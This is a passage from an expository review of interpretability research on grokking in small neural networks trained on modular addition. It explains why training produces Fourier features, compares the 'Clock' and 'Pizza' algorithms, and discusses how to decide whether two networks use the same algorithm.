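They got an earlier signal by changing the weight decay for 500 epochs at various points in training and recording how much sooner or later the network generalized. In one run, changes made early in the plateau had no consistent effect. From about epoch 5,000, stronger decay reliably sped up generalization and weaker decay delayed it, although test accuracy was still at chance and did not reach 95% until about epoch 9,600. Lin and Wang saw the same pattern in modular addition. But this method also depends on hindsight,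 because each altered copy has to train until it generalizes, and that one run required 3,310 copies. For the odd-or-even task, they also selected runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise, which only 105 of 1,000 had.

Other researchers are looking for warnings that do not require knowledge of the final algorithm. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the size of the weights typically changes at or after the jump, so it usually gives no advance warning. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) instead tracks how much the result of two training steps depends on their order, and treats a sustained tenfold rise as a warning. At low learning rates, the warning came within the first 3 to 5% of training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when a capability will appear in an individual run and gives error intervals and false-alarm rates. One of its indicators,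 which needed no labeled data, failed a confirmation test. These signals can show that a change is coming, but researchers still have to examine the network to find out what computation is forming.

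## Why training arrives at sine waves

Reverse engineering showed that the transformer adds with sine waves, and the progress measures showed those waves growing during training. Neither result explains why gradient descent produces them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* calls this the forward question and points out that training does not necessarily find a solution that the network can represent.

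Networks can also add without waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe such a solution for a two-layer network with no attention. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u has one weight for each value of a, v one for each value of b, and s one for each possible answer c. The neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² · s_c

to the logit of c. Their solution uses two neurons for each pair. For 60 + 70, both have nonzero weights only at a = 60, b = 70 and c = 17. The first neuron has weights 1, 1 and ¼, and the second has 1, −1 and −¼. When the input is 60 + 70, the first adds 1 to the logit of 17 and the second adds nothing. When only one of the numbers matches, they add ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For p = 113, a network of 25,538 such neurons answers every pair correctly, and its weights favor no frequency. It is a lookup table, and the same design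 could store any other table equally well.

### A solution written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down wave-shaped weights that solve the task in the same kind of network. A neuron with frequency k, and so with w = 2πk/p, has

u_a = cos(wa + φ₁), v_b = cos(wb + φ₂), s_c = cos(wc + φ₃).

Squaring u_a + v_b produces waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. After multiplication by s_c, the useful part of the result is

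½cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, this part no longer depends on the phases and peaks at the correct answer in every neuron. The other parts still depend on their phases. If those phases are random, these parts largely cancel across many neurons, so the solution becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

Gromov then trained such networks on addition modulo 97, using about half the table, a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent without weight decay. The networks grokked, and their weights were periodic, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ close to zero in most neurons. At a given width, the trained networks were more accurate than the handwritten one, because training had adjusted the phases to cancel better than random phases do. Training therefore produces something very close to Gromov's formula, but the formula does not explain why it does.

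### Why a large margin favors waves

Morwani and colleagues offer a reason based on the margin. For one pair, the margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and a network's margin is the smallest over all pairs. Larger weights alone can increase the margin, so a fair comparison has to hold their overall size fixed. They measure a neuron's size by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and limit the sum of the cubes of these sizes. Colin Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that if the penalty on large weights is very weak, the weights that minimize the training objective, cross-entropy loss plus the penalty, have close to the largest possible margin.

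To see why this favors waves, consider how far a single neuron puts the right answer ahead of the average wrong one. Averaged over all pairs, a wave contributes to this lead only if it has the same frequency in all three lists. With matching phases, the lead is proportional to

A₁B₁C₁ + A₂B₂C₂ + …,

where A, B and C are the amplitudes of each frequency in u, v and s. The limit on the neuron's size restricts the total of A² + B² + C² over all frequencies. Suppose this total is 3 and p = 7, so that there are three frequencies. A neuron that uses one frequency can have three amplitudes of 1, and the sum of products is 1. If it divides the total equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 and the sum is only 0.71. With three frequencies the sum is 0.58. Multiplying three amplitudes together rewards concentration. The neurons in a lookup table are spread over all frequencies,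 so they make poor use of their weights. For p = 113, the largest possible margin is about 7.6 times that of the lookup table described above, even when the table's weights are scaled as favorably as possible.

Different neurons should nevertheless use different frequencies, because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the earlier example with p = 7, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a lead of only 0.38 over the closest wrong answers. If the neurons split the same total size equally among all three frequencies, this lead rises to 1.17.

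Morwani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), then in every maximum-margin solution each neuron has a single frequency, the phases satisfy Gromov's condition, and each frequency appears in at least one neuron. In experiments with p = 71, networks with the squaring activation approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, that share was typically about 90%.

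The theorem describes the best weights, but gradient descent may stop before it reaches them. The theorem also assumes training on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs. Its prediction about single neurons fits the transformer fairly well, since most of the transformer's neurons each followed a single frequency, but its prediction about the whole network doesn't fit, because the transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies.

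### How one frequency wins inside a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks how the weights change from their random starting values. In this network, a and b share one list of input weights, so each frequency in a neuron has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ. Gromov's condition becomes ψ = 2φ. The proofs assume the squaring activation, cross-entropy loss, training on the full table by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, and very small starting weights.

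Small weights simplify the start of training, because the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. Lowering the loss is then almost the same as raising the right answer's lead over the average, the quantity that a single frequency maximizes in the work of Morwani and colleagues. Each neuron also changes in a way that depends only on its own weights, and within the neuron each frequency develops separately. Let α and β be a frequency's input and output amplitudes, and let D = 2φ − ψ be its misalignment. Then

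rate of change of α ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

rate of change of β ≈ p · α² · cos D

rate of change of D ≈ −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D.

When α and β start equal, D moves towards zero under the third equation, so the phases align. Under the first two equations, the amplitudes grow fastest when D is zero. With equal amplitudes, a frequency that starts 10 degrees out of alignment grows almost six times as fast as one that starts 80 degrees out. Its lead then widens, because a larger amplitude makes both growth and alignment faster. A frequency that starts more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first.

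The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism. The random starting weights give each frequency in a neuron an amplitude and a misalignment, and these determine which frequency comes to dominate. The paper proves that if all the frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably dominates. This would explain why the transformer's key frequencies looked arbitrary and changed with the starting weights.

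Each neuron settles on its frequency separately, so a wide network ends up with many frequencies. In an experiment with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, all 11 possible frequencies appeared, and the phases within each frequency were evenly spread. The paper proves that in an ideal network of this kind, nearly all the unwanted waves cancel, leaving only two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. With p = 113 and the input 60 + 70, the false peaks would be at 7 and 27, and the highest peak would be at the right answer, 17.

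The squaring activation makes the proofs manageable, but networks that use it often train badly because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. ReLU networks train more reliably, though a little of the dominant frequency leaks into its multiples, at a rate that falls with the square of the multiple.

To study grokking, the researchers trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with strong weight decay. The network first learned the training pairs that also appeared in reverse order, and only later those that did not. Since a and b share their input weights, it could not distinguish 5 + 9 from 9 + 5, so it also got test pairs right when their reverse was in the training set. These pairs brought test accuracy to about 70%, while the network got all the other test pairs wrong. By then, each neuron had begun to develop a leading frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. The loss kept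 strengthening the leading frequencies while weight decay removed the noise, and the test loss fell sharply. From around step 10,000, weight decay slowly removed the remaining noise.

This timeline resembles the three phases in the transformer, except that the weights here kept growing until the last stage, whereas the transformer's weights were already shrinking while the circuit formed. The timeline is based on measurements, because the proofs cover only networks trained on the full table.

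Training does not always make a neuron settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs cases in which a single-neuron network fails to do so, and shows that the failure persists under several natural versions of gradient descent. The result of Morwani and colleagues requires a much wider network. The counterexample does not rule out sine waves in general, but it means that the result for single neurons depends on conditions such as how training starts.

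### Deriving the waves from the data

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that the lottery ticket analysis starts by breaking the weights down into Fourier waves, which assumes that these waves are relevant to modular addition. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the training data.

It starts from statistics it calls probability signatures. With a fixed at some value x, these record how often each b occurs with each answer. In the full table, every b occurs with exactly one answer, b + x, so the record is all zeros except for a single line of equal entries, shifted by x places. The value of a alone gives no information about the answer, since all 113 answers are equally likely. Simpler statistics therefore cancel out of the equations for small weights, and the data influence early training mainly through these shifts.

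Waves are the patterns that survive a shift. Moving cos(wy) along by x places gives cos(wy + wx), the same wave with a different phase. To find all such patterns, the paper looks for lists F that a shift of one place only multiplies by a constant:

F(y + 1) = ωF(y).

After p shifts the list is back where it started, so ω^p must equal 1. The only solutions are the waves of the Fourier basis, with each sine and cosine combined into one complex number. In terms of these waves, the training equations separate by frequency. Each frequency has one strength in each of a neuron's three lists. Each of these three strengths grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it.

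Weight decay therefore sets a threshold. The product of two small strengths is very small, so a frequency grows only if its starting values are favorable enough to overcome the decay. The researchers saw this in a network with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, which they trained on 80% of the pairs after giving a tenth of those pairs random labels. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew each had a strongly dominant frequency. Without weight decay, the network learned every training label, including the wrong ones, and got no test pairs right. With a suitable amount of weight decay, it generalized and did not learn the wrong labels.

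Despite this objection, the lottery ticket proofs are not circular, because any list of weights is a sum of waves and the proofs establish what happens to those waves. But the choice of waves came from earlier reverse engineering, so that analysis gives no guidance on a task whose solution nobody has seen. Probability signatures provide some guidance for such tasks. For XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers and writes a 1 wherever they differ, the same calculation yields the Hadamard basis, a set of patterns made of +1s and −1s. In networks trained on XOR of the numbers 0 to 63, neurons concentrated on single patterns from this basis emerged and grew.

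They also tested whether the simplified equations predict which frequency becomes dominant in each neuron. With p = 7 and 50 neurons, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of these. Guessing among three frequencies would succeed about a third of the time, so the result is encouraging, although the network was tiny and trained on the full table. The derivation assumes small weights and an activation that is smooth and curved at zero. The main experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which has a corner at zero and needs a separate argument. The researchers do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

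### Training on part of the table

A proof about a network trained on the full table can explain the shape of its weights, but not why a network succeeds on unseen pairs. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), which analyzes how a related network learns frequencies, states that its own results have this limit.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) examines how the amount of training data affects what two-layer networks with squared-error loss learn. At first the output weights fit the training labels using neurons that are still nearly random, which amounts to memorizing. The training signal that reaches the neurons then shrinks until it is proportional to the weight decay, but it still carries information about the labels. This signal pushes each neuron's weights toward higher values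 of an "energy" that measures how strongly the neuron's output varies with the right answer. Tian proves that for the squaring activation, the full table and odd p, every peak of this energy is a single frequency. These peaks remain if there are enough training pairs, but with too few, neurons can end up at peaks that do not generalize.

Once some neurons have learned their frequencies, the signal shifts towards the frequencies still missing. In the lottery ticket account, the variety of frequencies comes instead from each neuron's independent start. Weight decay also matters in Tian's account, and in an experiment with 40% of the pairs for p = 71, the network grokked only with weight decay. Gromov's networks grokked without it, so the remnant cannot be the only route. Tian's equations allow another, because a useful signal also reaches the neurons briefly at the start of training.

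### The distance to the transformer

The theoretical results all concern simpler networks than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart.

| Work | Network | Activation | Loss | Share of pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | one-layer transformer | ReLU | cross-entropy | 30% |
| Gromov | two layers | square | squared error | about half |
| Morwani and colleagues | two layers, at least 4(p − 1) neurons | square | cross-entropy with a weak penalty | all |
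| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | two layers, tiny starting weights | square in proofs, ReLU in experiments | cross-entropy | all in proofs, 75% for grokking |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | two layers, small starting weights | smooth, mainly GELU | cross-entropy | all in the main derivation, 80% in the main experiments |
| Tian | two layers | square | squared error | all for the energy peaks, 40% in an experiment |

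The biggest gap in these proofs is attention. In the transformer, two attention heads form products of waves before the MLP does, and none of the proofs covers that step. The proofs make it unsurprising that the transformer uses waves, but they don't prove that it had to.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, provide some evidence about transformers. They use a task's symmetry to calculate, before training, which small set of patterns the embedding should end up using. For modular addition, these are the cosine and sine of a single frequency. They note that symmetry does not guarantee that gradient descent will end there, so they tested whether it does. Their main task was combining the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. In 20 networks without attention, a median of 90.5% of the embedding's squared size ended up in the predicted patterns, compared with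 13.3% by chance. When they confined the embedding to those patterns from the start, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks confined to random patterns instead could not even fit the training data.

Jeong and colleagues also eliminated the delay in transformers with one to twelve layers by imposing the predicted patterns. This shows that transformers generalize quickly once they have the right patterns, but it doesn't explain why unconstrained training finds those patterns. Symmetry also doesn't determine which frequencies a network will use for modular addition. When p is prime, any one frequency is enough to tell all the numbers apart, so the choice depends on the starting weights and the course of training.

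## The second algorithm that Zhong et al. found

The theory predicts that a network will store numbers as waves, but once the embedding has placed each number on a circle, the network can combine two points on it in more than one way. Several studies of tasks from group arithmetic to linear regression had suggested that networks trained on well-understood tasks rediscover known algorithms, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed seemed a good example. Zhong and colleagues asked how reliably this happens and found networks that add using circles but do not use the Clock algorithm.

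### Two nearly identical networks

Zhong et al. worked with p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs, and trained on 80% of them. Their two main networks are one-layer transformers of the same size as the one described earlier. The input is just a and b, with no equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the position of b.

Model B has ordinary attention. In Model A, the researchers replaced every attention weight with 1, so each head adds up information from a and b the same way whatever the numbers are. Both networks answer every pair correctly and place the numbers on circles in their embeddings.

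Ordinary attention can form the products that the Clock algorithm needs, but constant attention can only add. The neurons of Model A therefore receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings, and any further step has to come from ReLU. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model B uses the Clock algorithm and Model A a different one, which they named the Pizza algorithm. (One sentence in the fourth section of their paper has the two models the wrong way round.)

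### Averaging two points on a circle

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same lookup as the Clock, which puts a at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and b at (cos(wb), sin(wb)). It then takes the midpoint of the two. By the school identities for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the large brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b, and it moves the midpoint inwards along a line through the center. All pairs a and b whose sums have the same remainder have their midpoints on the same line. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite pizza slices, and the network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

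On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 lie at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees. Doubling that gives 120 degrees, the position of 4. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, because 16 − 12 = 4. They lie at 210 and 270 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 240 degrees, opposite the first midpoint. Doubling 240 gives 480 degrees, a full turn plus 120, which is again the position of 4.

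Doubling an angle exactly would require a product, but absolute values come close:

cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|.

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the simplest version of the algorithm, if the midpoint has coordinates x and y, the network computes

α = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

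β = |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b)).

The last step is the Clock's, a comparison with every possible answer c:

score of c = α cos(wc) + β sin(wc) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 1 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, x is 0.43 and y is 0.75, so α is about −0.32 and β is about 0.61. The answer 4 then scores 0.69, ahead of 3 with 0.61 and 5 with 0.58. For 7 and 9, x is −0.43 and y is −0.75, but the absolute values remove the difference in sign, so the scores are the same as for 1 and 3.

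Trained networks double the angle more accurately, using many neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* describes how they do it in networks with constant attention. Apart from its scale, and the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ outputs ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) and adds this to the logit of c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

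Integrating over a full turn of φ gives ∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and w is a frequency.

In the network the paper examines most closely, the neurons' sum came within 3 to 5% of the integral at each of the four key frequencies. The angle doubles because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, a relation that the theory of two-layer networks also predicts.

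### Opposite pairs

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm cannot tell one pair of opposite numbers from another. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs after averaging, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. In the formula, a difference of 6 makes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| equal to cos 90°, which is 0, so all twelve answers score 0.

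When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but two can be nearly opposite. With p = 59, they can be 29 steps apart, and the factor is then only 0.027. The right answer still has the highest score in theory, but a slight error anywhere in the network could change the result.

Each frequency arranges the numbers differently around its circle, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The three main circles in Model A have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite at frequency 17, where the factor is 0.027, but the factors at the other two frequencies are 0.53 and 0.34. Adding the formula's scores for the three circles gives 0.90 for the right answer and 0.82 for its closest rival. The lead is narrow, but it no longer depends on the circle at frequency 17.

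*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls this kind of combination majority voting. With the squaring activation from its proofs, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| becomes its square, or half of 1 + cos(w(a − b)). Multiplying the second term by the Clock's score gives

cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(2a − c)) + ½cos(w(2b − c)).

Over all frequencies, these add up to the false peaks at 2a and 2b described earlier. The false peaks are lower than the peak at the right answer for every pair, including pairs that a single circle could not handle.

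Other network designs also need several circles. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added. When they isolated a single circle, the network could not do the task. The loss was still high with two circles and close to zero with three.

Model A also contains a more specific remedy. Each of its three main circles has a partner with twice the frequency, on which a pair that was nearly opposite lies close together, since doubling half a turn gives a full turn. If w belongs to the main circle, the partner adds

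−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of c. For a nearly opposite pair, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the partner supports the right answer where the main circle is weakest. For a pair that is close together on the main circle, it works against the right answer, but there the main circle has strength to spare.

Removing these partners had little effect on the finished network, which still answered 99.7% of pairs correctly. In a network with constant attention that had trained for only 600 epochs, removing a partner circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the partners form early in training, when the main circles are not enough on their own, and that weight decay later shrinks the partners.

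### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues needed ways to recognize the two algorithms without dissecting each network by hand, so they defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetry, relies on the fact that the Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit would change if each number in that embedding changed slightly. For a given a, b and c, let g_a and g_b be the gradients of c's logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Gradient symmetry is the average of

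(g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|)

over many choices of a, b and c. It equals 1 when the two gradients always point the same way.

In a pure Pizza, a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's, so the measure is 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the algorithm multiplies them. For a single ideal Clock circle, the expression equals cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. On a random sample of 100 combinations, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score is almost exactly that of a pure Pizza. Model B clearly does not treat the embeddings symmetrically, but its score is also some way from the zero of an ideal Clock.

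The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. When c is the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) equals 1, so the Pizza's score reduces to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| and depends only on the difference between a and b. The Clock gives the correct answer the same score for every pair. To calculate distance irrelevance, take all the pairs with a given difference, find the standard deviation of their correct logits, and average this over the differences. Then divide by the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs:

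distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within a difference) / (overall standard deviation).

A distance irrelevance of 0 means the difference completely determines the correct logit, and a value near 1 means it has almost no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard values up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock. If the two measures disagree, the researchers use distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and gradient symmetry to rule out a Clock.

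The correct logits of an exact Clock would not vary, so for Model B the measure reflects only departures from the algorithm. Model B's correct logits varied systematically with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong et al. could only guess that the last step of the algorithm was imperfect.

Zhong et al. got a clearer view by isolating single circles. For each of Model A's three main circles, they reduced the embedding to two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then compared all 205,379 logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% is therefore not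 evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

When reduced to one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected from the argument about opposite pairs. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. With three circles and nothing else, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. Model A was still 99.7% accurate when it lost only the partner circles, so something else in its embedding must also help.

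Zhong and colleagues also found the algorithm in the weights of another network, which has no attention and passes the sum of the embeddings through two layers of neurons. Almost every neuron in the first layer served only one circle. For one circle, they used the learned weights of all 44 of its neurons to calculate their combined contribution for a point at angle t, and got something very close to 8cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle. The network stayed at 100% accuracy without the second layer's ReLU. Finding the algorithm in the weights is stronger evidence than a good fit to the logits, because the researchers can point to the neurons that double the angle.

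A fit to the logits of a whole network can mislead. *Modular addition without black-boxes* compared the two formulas with all the logits of a constant-attention network, without isolating circles. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula for 86%. But when the researchers counted only the part of each neuron's output that comes from the absolute value, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% and the Clock formula for 85%.

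The cause is a weaker wave that most of the neurons carry at twice their main frequency. It strengthens the right answer for nearly opposite pairs, as the partner circles do in Model A, which evens out the logits until they look like a Clock's. The researchers trained this network with far weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues used, which may be why the correction remained. The network's main computation is still the Pizza's, but its complete set of scores suggests a Clock.

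### Changing the strength of attention

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that lie between Model A and Model B. If M is the table of attention weights a head computes and J a table of ones, the head uses

M′ = r · M + (1 − r) · J,

where r is the attention rate. At r = 0 the network is like Model A, and at r = 1 it is like Model B.

They first trained networks of width 128, meaning that their vectors had 128 numbers, with attention rates chosen at random between 0 and 1. Among networks with circular embeddings and perfect validation accuracy, low rates gave Pizzas and high rates gave Clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, this change occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks.

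Their explanation, which they did not test separately, is that extra width makes the linear layers more powerful, while an attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors are. But if the boundary keeps moving, a wide enough network should be able to use the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. They trained transformers of width 1,024 at r = 1 and, after several attempts, obtained one with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A Pizza therefore does not require constant attention, but we cannot tell from one success how often wide transformers learn one.

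Both algorithms and the change between them also appeared with GELU instead of ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two numbers, and with an equals sign added to the input. Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded, so a network that ends as a Clock may begin with something closer to averaging.

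Later measurements make the division look less clear. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, recalculated both measures for hundreds of networks with p = 59, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetry instead of a sample of 100. The scores of networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention overlapped substantially. Gradient symmetry separated the two types better than distance irrelevance did, but neither measure always separated them. The networks with ordinary attention had a wide range of scores. They were trained differently, with much weaker weight decay, so the result does not contradict the measurements on Models A and B, but it does mean that a network's type of attention is not enough to predict its scores.

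### Networks without circles

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that failed their test for circles. The test uses a measure they call circularity. For each of the first four principal components of the embedding, they calculate how much of the variation across the 59 numbers a wave of a single frequency can account for, and then they average the four results. A score of 100% means that all four components are pure waves. Networks needed at least 99.5% to count as circular, and Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

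| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The clear division between Clocks and Pizzas therefore applies to about a third of the one-layer networks and a small minority of the deeper ones. Plots of the excluded embeddings showed numbers arranged along a line or along looping curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left open how the networks with these embeddings add.

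Zhong et al. also tried simpler networks without attention. Networks that added the two embeddings gave results closer to the Pizza. Those that received the embeddings side by side had non-circular embeddings more often, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. One of these had circular embeddings, but the pattern in its logits resembled the Clock's without matching it.

Some embeddings may appear non-circular because of how they were tested rather than because of the networks themselves. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined embeddings with looping shapes and found that each loop came from plotting two components with different frequencies against each other. Plotting components with the same frequency gave circles. The researchers consider the question of non-circular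 embeddings answered.

This explains the loops in the plots but not the low scores. Circularity rates each component separately, so a component that is a pure wave gets the maximum score regardless of the neighboring component's frequency. Ding and colleagues found that principal components only loosely match the circles that a Fourier transform reveals, which is a more likely reason for the low scores. If two circles are about the same size, one component can be a mixture of both and score low, even though the network has both circles. Some of the excluded networks could then be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas, but it is unknown how many, because circularity alone cannot distinguish a mixture of waves from something new.

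### What follows for explaining generalization

Models A and B had the same task and the same kind of training, and both add every pair correctly, but their different mechanisms explain their success on unseen pairs differently. In a Clock, the right answer is equally secure for every held-out pair, because the angles always add up correctly. In a Pizza, a held-out pair gets the right answer because its midpoint lies on the same line as the midpoints of training pairs with the same remainder, and how secure that answer is depends on the distance between the two numbers. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on one circle, the model relies on the other circles.

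Someone who mistook Model A for a Clock would have predicted all 3,481 answers correctly. They would discover the mistake only by removing two of the three circles, after which Model A's accuracy, unlike a Clock's, collapses at certain differences between the two inputs.

The findings also limit what researchers can infer about other networks from dissecting one. Nanda and colleagues had attributed some variation of their algorithm to every network that generalized after training with weight decay, often because a sum of cosines fitted its logits well. The constant-attention network in *Modular addition without black-boxes* would pass that test, with 98% of the variance explained, although its neurons never receive a product from the attention heads. Nanda and colleagues may still have been right about their own transformers, since ordinary attention at moderate width favors the Clock. But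 changing the attention or the width, even for unrelated reasons, can produce a different mechanism. To make a claim about a class of networks, researchers have to examine many networks in it with a measure that can distinguish the candidate algorithms.

On other tasks, a difference of this kind can determine which new inputs a network handles correctly. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists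 almost perfectly.

The one-layer solutions also failed on lists of consecutive integers, even short ones. Such lists are so rare among random lists of 16 numbers that ordinary testing would almost never include one. However, when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer did better on longer inputs than those that used both.

Inputs to modular addition have a fixed length, so we can't test whether the Clock and the Pizza give different answers on longer ones. This makes it less obvious how different the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja et al. and McCracken et al. argue that they are versions of a single algorithm, and whether that is right depends on what makes two computations the same.

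## When two networks count as using the same algorithm

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on the same or related tasks converge on the same internal solution. If it is true, a researcher who analyzes one network also learns about the others. To test it, researchers must decide how similar two networks' solutions have to be to count as the same.

The strictest standard is identical weights. Almost no two networks meet it, since even reordering the neurons changes the list of weights without changing the computation. A looser standard requires only that the networks go through the same steps, so two networks that add angles use the same algorithm even if they rely on different frequencies. By this standard, a network that uses the Clock and one that uses the Pizza have different algorithms, though they might still share a more abstract plan, such as using several waves to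 narrow down the answer. A standard that required only identical outputs would also count a complete lookup table as the same algorithm.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one in which no two programs are the same and one in which all programs that compute the same function are. Most people want something in between, since quicksort and mergesort both sort lists and yet seem different. The paper treats the choice of where to draw the line as subjective. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) adds that the answer can depend on what the algorithms are for, and that a chain of tiny changes can lead from one algorithm to a very different one. Zhong and colleagues built a similar chain when they varied the attention rate between Model A and Model B. A 2025 paper, also titled *When are two algorithms the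 same?*, proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of only deciding whether they are the same.

### Groups and cosets

Much of the argument about universality concerns groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave every other unchanged, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. Adding 0 changes nothing, and 2 undoes 4 because their sum, 6, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 6.

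Within this group, 0, 2 and 4 form a smaller group, or subgroup, since adding any two of them gives one of the three. Shifting the subgroup by 1 gives {1, 3, 5}. These two sets are the subgroup's cosets, and together they cover the whole group. The subgroup {0, 3} has three cosets: {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. For any subgroup of this group, the cosets of two numbers determine the coset of their sum. For example, an odd number plus an even number is always odd.

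The main test case is a larger group, S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

### Multiplying matrices or tracking objects

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to any finite group. They used representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that combining members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and each frequency gives one irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones. Their algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

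trace of ρ(abc⁻¹),

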